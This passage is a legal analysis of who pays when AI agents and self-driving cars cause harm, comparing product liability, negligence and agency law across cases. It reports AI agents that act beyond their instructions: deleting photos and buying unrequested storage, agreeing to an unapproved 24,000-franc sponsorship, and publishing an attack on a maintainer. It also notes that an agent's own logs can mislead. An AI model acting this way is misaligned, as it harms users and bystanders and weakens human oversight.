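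### One deletion in Texas and France

Suppose a woman in Texas and a man in France ask the same agent to clear the temporary files from their laptops. The developer released the agent in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers, and France has put the directive into law. On each laptop, the agent permanently deletes a folder of family photos and a folder of designs for a client. It then buys a year of online storage that neither customer asked for. Each customer pays 800 dollars or euros to recover the photos, loses a fee of 5,000 for the designs and spends 300 on the storage.

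The Texan must first persuade a court that the agent is a product. Texas law then requires her to prove that a safer alternative design existed, and the recycle bin is a good candidate. She can get the developer's records through discovery, the American pre-trial process for obtaining evidence from an opponent. But the lost fee and the storage are probably economic losses that product liability doesn't cover. Her claim for the photos depends on whether the court treats data as property.

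The Frenchman can easily show that the agent is a product. Deleting photos during a routine clean-up looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court might presume a defect. He can recover the 800, because the directive covers the loss of data not used for work. He can't recover the price of the storage. He also can't recover the fee, because the designs were for work.

| | Texas | France |
|---|---|---|
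| Is the agent a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| How does the customer show a defect? | By proving a safer alternative design | By showing that the agent lacked the safety the public may expect, possibly with a presumption |
| Family photos (800) | Uncertain | Recoverable |
| Client designs (5,000) | Probably not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Unwanted storage (300) | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

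The French customer would therefore recover 800 of the 6,100 he lost, and the Texan might recover nothing. If the French customer had a free backup of the photos, he would have no loss to claim. He also couldn't claim for the photos if he used them in his professional portfolio, because the directive excludes data that people use even partly for work.

An injury would change the result much more. Suppose the agent also deleted the settings for an insulin pump, and each customer spent a week in hospital. Under both legal systems, people can claim compensation for injuries caused by defective products, including any income they lose as a result. The customers could therefore claim the 5,000 fee if they lost it because they were in hospital, but not if they lost it because the agent deleted the designs.

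### What product liability does not reach

An AI agent that shops, files documents or manages accounts will more often lose people's money than injure them. The EU directive excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury, damaged property or lost data. It also excludes privacy violations and discrimination, so it wouldn't help someone rejected by an AI recruitment agent because of their age. Other laws may cover these harms, but victims who rely on them don't get the directive's help in proving their case.

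Contracts can leave financial losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's contracts do this for losses caused by its AI agent. The directive bans such terms only for claims that it creates, so the ban doesn't apply here. An unfair term might still be invalid under consumer law.

The directive compensates only human beings, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI over the July intrusion. OpenAI might also have had a defense, because the main model involved was an internal prototype and a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. American law lets companies bring product claims, but Hugging Face would have had trouble arguing that a prototype OpenAI never sold was a product on the market.

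Sometimes no one can identify a defect behind the harm. An agent may make a mistake once and then do the same task correctly a thousand times, so an expert can't reproduce the failure. The EU presumptions help, but the victim must still show that a defect was likely. In the United States, a rare mistake may count as an accident that was too expensive to prevent.

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user asked. Suppose someone types "delete everything from before 2020", forgetting that the folder contains their wedding photos. If the agent permanently deletes the photos without asking, the user could argue that people often give careless instructions and that a safe design would allow for this. If the agent first shows them the photos and they confirm, the product is probably not defective. In the Australian gym booking case, the customer whom the agent allegedly removed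 lost only a place in a class, so neither product liability system would compensate them even if the agent was defective.

### The directive the EU withdrew

Victims without a product claim usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make this easier. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and financial losses wherever national law allowed claims for them.

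The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The agent incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another Socialist, Alex Agius Saliba, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in an October debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a law that also applies to testing and development, which could cover an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's.

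Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. That is a reasonable argument against more regulation, but the Act mostly covers what companies must do and how authorities can punish them. It doesn't give the French customer a way to recover his 5,000. The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove but still required it, so it would have helped him only if he could show that the developer had been careless.

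## Should the machine be judged as a product or as a driver?

In the French customer's case, carelessness could mean that the developer designed the agent carelessly. It could also mean that the agent did something a careful person would not have done, and that the developer might be held responsible for it.

Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a cyclist. A court could apply a defect test and ask whether the car's design was acceptable. The cyclist might then have to show that the maker could have fitted a better system for recognising traffic lights at a reasonable cost. Or the court could apply a conduct test and ask whether running the light fell below what a careful person would have done. Careful drivers stop at red lights, so the cyclist would probably win without anyone examining the software. Under either test, the company would pay any damages.

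The two tests sometimes give different results, such as when a well-designed system makes a mistake that no careful driver would make, or when a badly designed one causes a crash that no human could have avoided.

### A car accused of careless driving

Most legal scholars expected people injured by self-driving cars to bring product liability claims. Oscar Nilsson's lawyer brought a different kind of claim. In December 2017, Nilsson was riding a motorcycle through heavy traffic in San Francisco when he collided with a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. Casey (2019) reconstructs the crash in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*. The car was travelling at 12 miles per hour and began to move into the lane on its left. Nilsson, who was riding between lanes at about 17 miles per hour, accelerated into the space it was leaving. A minivan ahead then slowed down, the car moved back into its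 original lane, and the two collided. Nilsson fell and injured his neck and shoulder.

Nilsson sued General Motors and accused the car itself of negligent driving, alleging that it "veered into an adjacent lane of traffic without regard for a passing ...". He did not blame the human safety driver sitting in the car. Casey found no earlier American lawsuit that accused a robot of negligence.

The police blamed Nilsson for passing on the right when it wasn't safe. General Motors settled in 2018 without admitting that the car was at fault (Engadget, *GM settles with motorcyclist over accident with self-driving Bolt*, 2018), so no court decided whether a car can drive negligently.

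A trial would have needed different evidence under each test. Under a conduct test, the lawyers would have argued over whether a careful driver would have looked for a motorcycle before abandoning the lane change, and whether Nilsson was careless too. Under a defect test, Nilsson would have needed an expert to explain what was wrong with the lane-changing software and how Cruise could have improved it.

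Casey argues that courts can often infer fault from the circumstances of an accident, without finding a faulty line of code. Self-driving cars make this easier because they record so much. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a truck driver's account implied that the Tesla had been going faster than 85 miles per hour, but the car's data showed 74. The data also showed that the Tesla's driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when he should have been holding it. Such records are less useful to injured people who have to get them from the company they are suing.

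### The computer driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, would make claims like Nilsson's an ordinary part of the law. William Widen is a law professor, and Philip Koopman is an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety. They want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver". If a computer driver injured someone by behaving in a way that would be negligent for a human, the injured person could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The manufacturer would have a human driver's usual defences, such as showing that the victim was partly at fault. States would continue to regulate driving, and the federal government equipment.

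The machine is compared with a careful human driver rather than a typical one. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) calls for a "reasonable driver" standard and rejects an "average driver" one. The model statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) holds the computer to at least the care of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances.

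Traffic law sets out many of a driver's duties. In the United States, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is generally considered negligent automatically. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a car with a reclining seat whose maker invites the owner to take a nap. While the owner sleeps, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the owner. Koopman and Widen say the law on such cases is unsettled, and they would hold the manufacturer responsible.

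Koopman and Widen would not excuse the manufacturer just because its cars are safer overall. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Likewise, a driver with a perfect record for 40 years is still guilty if they get drunk and crash after running a red light.

This proposal is mainly about who pays after a crash. It also argues that computer drivers should meet the standards of criminal law, but a liability statute would not by itself let the police fine a company for an illegal U-turn that hurt nobody.

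### Judging the whole fleet

The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld would give the fleet's record much more weight. If a fully functioning self-driving system causes a crash, he would look at how the whole fleet performs rather than at the circumstances of that crash. The manufacturer would meet its duty to design the system safely if testing before sale showed the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk.

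This makes sense because one design decision affects every car that runs the software. For example, a program that brakes sooner might save a pedestrian in one place and cause a rear-end collision in another. A court that looks only at the rear-end collision won't see the benefit.

Comparing robotaxis fairly with human drivers is difficult. Koopman and Widen point out that American roads have about one death for every 74 million miles driven, while robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo's fleet is much larger now, so the shortage of data is less serious, but a fair comparison still needs similar vehicles and driving conditions. A new robotaxi on empty streets in good weather will look safe beside the average American car, which is about 12 years old, and some human drivers are drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold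 by road type alone.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, uses fleet data only to decide which liability test applies. The manufacturer would first have to prove that its system is safer on average than a person. If it succeeded, a court would ask whether the computer's act was negligent, regardless of how well the company had designed it. If it failed, strict liability would apply. For example, if Tesla predicted one death every 200 million miles, but injured people showed that the real figure was one every 50 million, Abbott would return the company to strict liability.

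Abbott worries that current law discourages safer machines, because people are liable only for carelessness while makers of machines are strictly liable. This overstates how strict the law is, since an injured person must still prove a defect, and Casey considers "strict" a misnomer when the complaint is about design.

Abbott would also raise the standard over time. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would compare human drivers with computers, so a person could do their best and still be liable. Eventually, courts would compare computers with other computers too.

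### Who recovers after 20 crashes?

The figures in this example are invented. Over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100 crashes, a self-driving fleet has 20. In each of the 20, the fleet's car injures somebody who did nothing wrong, and the injury costs that person $100,000. A careful human would have avoided 5 of these crashes. A software change costing $600,000 would have prevented 8, including 3 of the 5 that a careful human would have avoided.

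The table uses the American defect test, which requires a reasonable alternative design. The software change qualifies as one because it would have cost $600,000 and prevented $800,000 of harm.

| Crashes | Avoidable by a careful human? | Preventable by the software change? | Conduct test | Defect test | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| 2 | Yes | No | Paid | Not paid | Paid |
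| 5 | No | Yes | Not paid | Paid | Paid |
| 10 | No | No | Not paid | Not paid | Paid |
| Total | | | $500,000 to 5 people | $800,000 to 8 people | $2 million to 20 people |

The tests give different results for seven people. Two were in crashes that a careful human would have avoided but the software change would not have prevented, perhaps because the car misread an unusual reflection. The other five were in crashes that happened too fast for any human to avoid but that better software could have prevented, as might happen when a child runs out from behind a van.

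Under Geistfeld's approach, the manufacturer would compensate nobody if it had given an adequate warning and its tests had predicted this record, because the fleet is five times as safe as human drivers. Under Abbott's approach, it would compensate the same 5 people as under the conduct test. Under Abbott's later standard, it would compensate 12 people if rival systems would have avoided 12 of the crashes.

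A conduct test on its own gives the company too little reason to improve. Under that test, the company pays for only 3 of the 8 crashes that the $600,000 change would prevent, so making the change would save it $300,000 in damages. Under the defect test or strict liability, the change would save it $800,000, so the company would make it.

Strict liability is most likely to discourage machines that are only slightly safer than people, so Abbott's concern about it matters most for them. Suppose careless driving caused 70 of the 100 human crashes in the example, at the same cost per crash. Drivers and their insurers would have owed $7 million, while the fleet would owe $2 million even if it paid for all 20 of its crashes. But a fleet that had 90 crashes would owe $9 million under strict liability, despite being safer than human drivers.

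There is also a moral argument for paying all 20. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people owe each other a kind of care that a machine cannot give, because it does not perceive or act as a human would. Someone who hands this care over to a machine should therefore compensate the people it harms, even if using it was reasonable.

### When a human is still driving

*Benavides v. Tesla*, which produced a $243 million verdict over an Autopilot crash, leaves open whether courts should treat a machine as a driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon,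 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay in control, so McGee was still the driver under ordinary traffic law. The jury could judge him by the usual standard for human drivers and Tesla under product liability, without asking whether the car itself had driven carelessly.

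In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The verdict requires Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

Before the *Benavides* verdict, Casey thought that a driver who ignored Autopilot's warnings could not blame Tesla for failing to warn them. The National Transportation Safety Board was more critical of Tesla after investigating the 2016 crash. It accepted that Autopilot had worked as intended but said the system lacked safeguards against misuse by drivers. The verdict is closer to the board's view, because the jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had stopped watching the road.

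Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to the size of the punitive damages and to any duty to fit cars with non-standard features, and lists the appeal as pending.

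The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If Tesla remains liable, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

Widen and Koopman have proposed separate rules for cases where a human and a computer share the driving. Their paper *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* distinguishes four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. McGee's car would presumably have been in supervisory mode. Koopman says the rules for shared driving depend on whether the car monitors the driver effectively and whether the driver should reasonably have known to intervene. After a computer hands over control, Widen and Koopman's model statute gives the human some time during which a court cannot find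 them at fault, much as Britain's transition demand does.

These rules are meant to stop companies from using the human as a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. McGee would probably still be at fault, because he chose to look for his phone. But the manufacturer could not use his mistake to escape all liability if the car had failed to monitor him properly.

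### What counts as careful for an AI agent?

A conduct test can also work for an AI agent that does a job people do. A careful assistant asked to clear temporary files would not permanently delete a folder of family photos without checking. The Texan in the earlier example might find it easier to prove that the agent fell short of this standard than to prove that a safer alternative design existed. The test probably wouldn't help her recover the lost fee, though, because that loss is purely financial.

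Abbott would apply the negligence test only to tasks that a person could reasonably do, because otherwise there is no similar human conduct to compare with the machine's. A person could drive a taxi in place of its software but could not do the work of its engine, so the engine would remain an ordinary product.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for objective standards because intent is hard to find in an AI. These standards measure behaviour against what is reasonable, whatever the actor was thinking, and would apply to the people and companies that design or use the AI. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human with an AI. A firm that uses AI to do the work of a trusted financial adviser would still owe its clients the highest standard of care.

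Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a guilty state of mind partly to protect human freedom. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Without this requirement, people might be afraid to criticise the powerful. Software has no such fear, but a developer might respond to a stricter rule by making its chatbot refuse questions about politicians, which would leave users less informed. Ayres and Balkin accept that listeners have rights too, but do not think those rights justify a weaker standard for AI.

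If a chatbot produces a false list of someone's crimes, however, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over the training data, testing and filters, as a court would for a defective product. They don't treat the chatbot as a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to check sources before publishing, while a language model produces text by prediction. This contrast is weaker for today's agents, which can find and check sources before they answer, and it becomes more reasonable to expect a journalist's care from an agent as it takes on more of a journalist's work.

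Some tasks still have no human equivalent. No human assistant could place 10,000 orders in a minute, so it is pointless to ask how a careful one would have done it. A court could ask whether the developer should have limited the number of orders, but that is a question about design. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues suggest in *Position* using technical research to identify which harms developers should foresee and what precautions they could reasonably take.

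Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use the way an AI system works as evidence about the people behind it. They would examine three features:

- The goals the system pursues would stand in for intent.
- Its ability to predict results would stand in for foresight.
- Its safeguards would show how much care people had taken.

A court would then work out how the developer, the user and any companies in between had contributed to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. The court would hold it against the developer if it had put no limit on what the new agents could copy, and against the user if the user had removed such a limit.

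Safeguards are the most useful of the three kinds of evidence, because somebody decided whether to include them. Goals are a poorer substitute for intent. For example, the Hugging Face break-in served the models' goal, but that is not evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person.

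Herbosch, who would refine existing tort law rather than replace it, points out that courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A developer could then be liable if its model was trained on too few examples of cyclists at night, even if its engineers were careful and every copy of the model was identical. But a court would still have to decide how many examples were enough, which is much like deciding whether a design was reasonable.

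### Is a careful human the right standard?

A human standard may be too low for a machine. A self-driving car doesn't get tired or look at a phone, and it can watch in several directions at once. If the car only has to match a careful human driver, its maker can ignore crashes that the car could easily have avoided.

Widen and Koopman's proposal is less vulnerable to this objection because it also keeps product liability. In the fleet example, the five people in crashes too fast for a human could still claim that the design was defective. With both tests, 10 of the 20 people would be paid, compared with 5 under the conduct test alone. Widen and Koopman also want safety statistics to include crashes that are not the computer's fault. For example, a robotaxi fleet that brakes unexpectedly might be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, even if the driver behind is blamed every time.

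Comparing computers with other computers would raise the standard but make it harder to apply. An expert might have to simulate how a competitor's software would have handled the same junction, and the competitor would have little reason to share that software.

The cost of proving a claim depends on what went wrong. Koopman and Widen expect negligence claims to be cheaper than product claims after ordinary crashes. If a car ran a red light, a video might be enough. But if the complaint is that the car should have braked half a second sooner, both sides will probably need engineers under either test. Abbott's approach could add an argument about fleet statistics before the court considers the crash. Geistfeld's approach could make later cases cheaper because the same safety data would apply to each, though the savings would often come from ruling out the claim.

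Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham argue in the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability* that no single approach suits every use of AI. They would choose between negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation depending on the setting. Courts could then use a conduct test for a car that runs a red light and a defect test for an agent that places 10,000 orders in a minute. But some injured people would have to argue about which test applied before they could argue about what the machine did.

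## When does the company or person using an AI answer for its acts?

A court that judges an AI agent by the standards of a careful human must still decide who pays when the agent fails to meet them. That might be the agent's maker or whoever used the agent, such as an airline whose chatbot gives bad advice. The law has long held people responsible for what others do on their behalf, but it developed those rules for human helpers, who can agree to do a job, break a duty and be sued themselves.

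### A company's own words

The simplest approach treats the software's statement as the company's own. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but according to another page on the site, Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

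In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

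The tribunal didn't have to consider the chatbot's legal status or how it worked. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was easy because Air Canada's own website contradicted the chatbot.

A German court ruled in June 2026 that Google's AI summaries are Google's own statements. A search engine can usually argue that it only points to what other people have written, but that argument is weaker when the search engine writes the answer itself.

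### Deals that nobody approved

An agent's act is harder to treat as its user's own when the agent has gone beyond its instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

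If a human assistant had made this deal, Heyneman's liability would depend on whether the assistant had authority under agency law, which governs acting through other people. Actual authority comes from what Heyneman told the assistant to do, and he had not mentioned a sponsorship. Apparent authority comes from what Heyneman led the businessman to believe, for instance by introducing the assistant as his head of sponsorships. The assistant's own claim to have permission would not be enough. Without either kind, Heyneman would owe nothing unless he later accepted the deal, but the businessman could sue the assistant for claiming authority the assistant didn't have.

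Nobody can sue the software, so the loss has to fall on the businessman, Heyneman or the developer. Software can't be a legal agent either, because a legal agent has to be a person who agrees to act for someone else. The American Restatement of Agency calls computer programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. On that view, the software's message was Heyneman's own, as if he had sent it by accident.

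American law on electronic contracts already allows software to make a binding deal that no human has reviewed. This makes sense for an online shop that sells at listed prices, because a person set them, but less sense for an agent that negotiates its own terms.

A court could still borrow the test for apparent authority and ask what the businessman had reason to believe. He could fairly rely on the messages if they came from Heyneman's email account in Heyneman's name, but if they came from an account labelled as an AI assistant, he should perhaps have checked before counting on 24,000 francs.

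### Does the user's permission cover the developer?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about permission to enter an account. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that the assistant acts for the user and therefore has the user's permission.

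In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused her order later that month.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), helps Amazon. Facebook users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, but the court held that their consent was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. The court gave the example of a bank that bans someone for bringing a shotgun when he comes to open a friend's safe deposit box, which it can do even though the friend lent him the key.

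Under Chesney's reasoning, the visit is Perplexity's act as well as the user's, so the developer has to obey the conduct rule itself. This also makes intent easier to prove than in the Hugging Face break-in, because a company that keeps sending its agent to a website after being told to stop can hardly say it didn't mean to. The drawback is that a shop could then decide which agents its customers may use, and it might prefer its own.

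### When the vendor is the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the "agent" is a software company. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. He sued Workday, alleging that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

American discrimination law binds employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Judge Rita Lin, of the same San Francisco court, decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. She found it plausible that employers had given Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

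Treating Workday as the agent avoids the problem that software is not a legal person, since Workday is one. Lawyers normally prove that someone was an agent to make the principal pay, but Mobley wants to prove it to make Workday, the agent, pay.

On 22 June 2026 Lin let similar claims under California law go ahead. She disagreed with Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she did so because the California Supreme Court has held that an employer's agent is "directly liable" for the regulated work it does on the employer's behalf. She rejected a further theory, that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own job applicants, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

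None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to split up that group and to refuse class actions on the other claims, in filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses whether to use the tools and how to set them up, and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

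Lin took a different view when she first let the age group form in May 2025. She said the main question was whether the system disadvantaged applicants over 40, and that the same evidence could answer it for everyone, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). She will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

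Workday's best argument is that a human made the final decision. A vendor whose agent rejected candidates without asking anyone could not use it.

### Treating the software as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer itself was careful, which seems more generous to victims. The doctrine is hard to apply to an AI agent because software owes nobody a duty of care. A court would have to judge the agent as if it were a person and then hold the company liable for any wrongdoing it found.

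The employee must also have been doing the job. An employer still pays for a crash if a delivery driver was going a few streets out of the way for lunch (a "detour"), but usually doesn't if the driver had taken the van to the beach for the afternoon (a "frolic"). The distinction depends largely on whose purposes the driver was serving. That test is hard to apply to an AI agent that has no personal business to pursue.

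Liability also depends on control. A company that tells a worker how to do the job is usually an employer. A homeowner who hires an electrician to fix a light leaves the method to the electrician, so the homeowner is usually not liable for the electrician's mistakes. Most people who use an AI agent are more like the homeowner, because they ask for a result and let the agent work out the steps.

Yao builds a proposal on these old distinctions. A court would begin with the log of the interaction and find the step that did the harm. It would then ask:

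- Had the user set an overall goal?
- Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions that the user had granted?
- Did the agent do something risky, such as making an irreversible payment, without asking for confirmation?

If the steps connect, the agent was pursuing the user's goal by its own method, like the electrician. The user would be liable only if they controlled or knowingly approved the method. Otherwise, liability could fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent take such a step unchecked. If the agent had adopted a goal nobody gave it, Yao would treat this as a frolic, free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. If a person followed the agent's advice, responsibility would depend on how clearly the software had shown its sources and uncertainty.

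Yao applies this to four cases. The first two are *Garcia*, the Character.AI lawsuit, and the Davos sponsorship. In the third, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. In the fourth, a volunteer software maintainer rejected an AI agent's code in February 2026, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent had given it few instructions and had not read the post.

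| Case | What the agent did | Who would answer under Yao's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | Chose an unapproved way to reach the user's goal | The developer or deployer, if nothing limited its commitments; the user too, if he had given it blanket permission to pay |
| Invented court decisions | Gave a professional false research | Mainly the lawyers, if the software had warned them to check; otherwise the developer may share the blame |
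| Companion chatbot | Adopted a goal that nobody had given it | The developer |
| Attack on the volunteer | Published claims that nobody had reviewed | The person running it, depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave; the developer or deployer, if nothing required a review |

Yao would also set a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent would have to ask for confirmation before any high-risk act, show its level of confidence, periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Judges would find this easier to apply than a test of whether a model's output was reasonable, because they can see whether a confirmation step existed. If the records were missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled them.

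The proposal depends heavily on the log, which may include the agent's own account of what it was doing. Anthropic's experience with Claude's stated beliefs shows that such accounts can mislead. An agent can also record a plausible subgoal for almost any act. For example, it might write that publishing an attack would help get its code accepted, which would make the attack look like a method rather than a new goal.

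The comparison with contractors is also incomplete. When a homeowner isn't liable, the injured neighbour can still sue the electrician. Yao puts the developer in the electrician's place, but the developer may not owe the same duties. Strict product liability wouldn't cover a purely financial loss like the Davos sponsorship, so a claim against the developer would have to rest on negligence or a contract. The control test could also favour careless users, since giving vague instructions means exercising less control than giving precise ones. Yao answers that knowingly granting broad powers would count against the user.

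### Supervising something you can't open

Negligent supervision fits AI better than vicarious liability does, because it concerns what the humans did and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent itself did wrong. A company can be careless by choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it too much access or failing to watch it. The person whose agent attacked the volunteer might be liable if a careful person would not have let software publish claims about strangers without reading them first.

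Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects businesses to have people regularly review their agents' work, including pricing information, refunds and complaints, and to correct problems quickly, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. A shop that never checked how its agent handled refunds would struggle to show that it had been careful.

Supervising software still differs from supervising a person. A manager who has worked with someone for five years has a good idea of what that person will do next week. A business can review a thousand of a model's conversations in May, but the developer may replace that model in June.

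Many businesses, such as HubSpot's customers, can't inspect the model behind their agent, but they may still be liable for what it does. Air Canada would probably have lost even if it had bought its chatbot from someone else, because the customer was dealing with the airline.

Holding the business responsible is fairer than it may look, because the business has choices that the customer lacks. Suppose a hotel chain's booking agent saves $40,000 a year in wages and costs guests $60,000 in mistaken charges. The chain can't change the model, but it will switch the agent off or find a better one if it has to pay for those losses, whereas it will keep using the agent if guests bear them.

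Suppose instead that the agent saves $100,000. The chain will keep using it and pay the $60,000. Even if the developer could remove the fault for $10,000, it has no direct reason to, because the chain pays for the mistakes. The chain can threaten to leave or demand a contract under which the developer repays it, but a single small hotel has little power to do either. Making the user liable therefore protects the guests, but it doesn't always give the company that could fix the problem a reason to fix it.

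### What the terms of service do

Contracts can reverse these results. An agent's terms of service may require users to check everything it does, make them responsible for its actions in their accounts, and cap what the developer owes. If the cap is the last 12 months' fees, a customer who pays $20 a month and loses $5,000 to an unwanted purchase could recover at most $240, even with proof that the developer was careless.

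Consumer law limits such terms. Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in Britain on 24 November 2026, after several weeks of discussions with the CMA. The CMA (2026) says Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, but does not list the changes. It also says that terms should match a product's marketing and should not surprise consumers about who is responsible if something goes wrong. A company that advertises an agent as able to handle the shopping alone would have trouble relying on a clause that tells the customer to check every order.

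The CMA also advises people to check their agent's settings regularly and to consider starting with the most limited mode. This is sensible advice, but a developer might use it to argue that a customer who didn't check the settings was partly to blame.

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. The volunteer the agent attacked had not accepted any, so no terms could prevent him from suing the agent's developer.

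Companies usually divide the risk between themselves by contract. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the split between an AI's developer and its deployer largely to contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That assumption is realistic for Microsoft, which built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, but a café that signs up for an ordering agent will usually have to accept the standard terms.

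### Laws that reject the autonomy excuse

Some legislatures have banned the kind of argument that Air Canada made. California's AB 316 bars both developers and users of an AI from blaming its autonomy in their defense, so it applies to a shop with a chatbot as much as to the company that trained the model.

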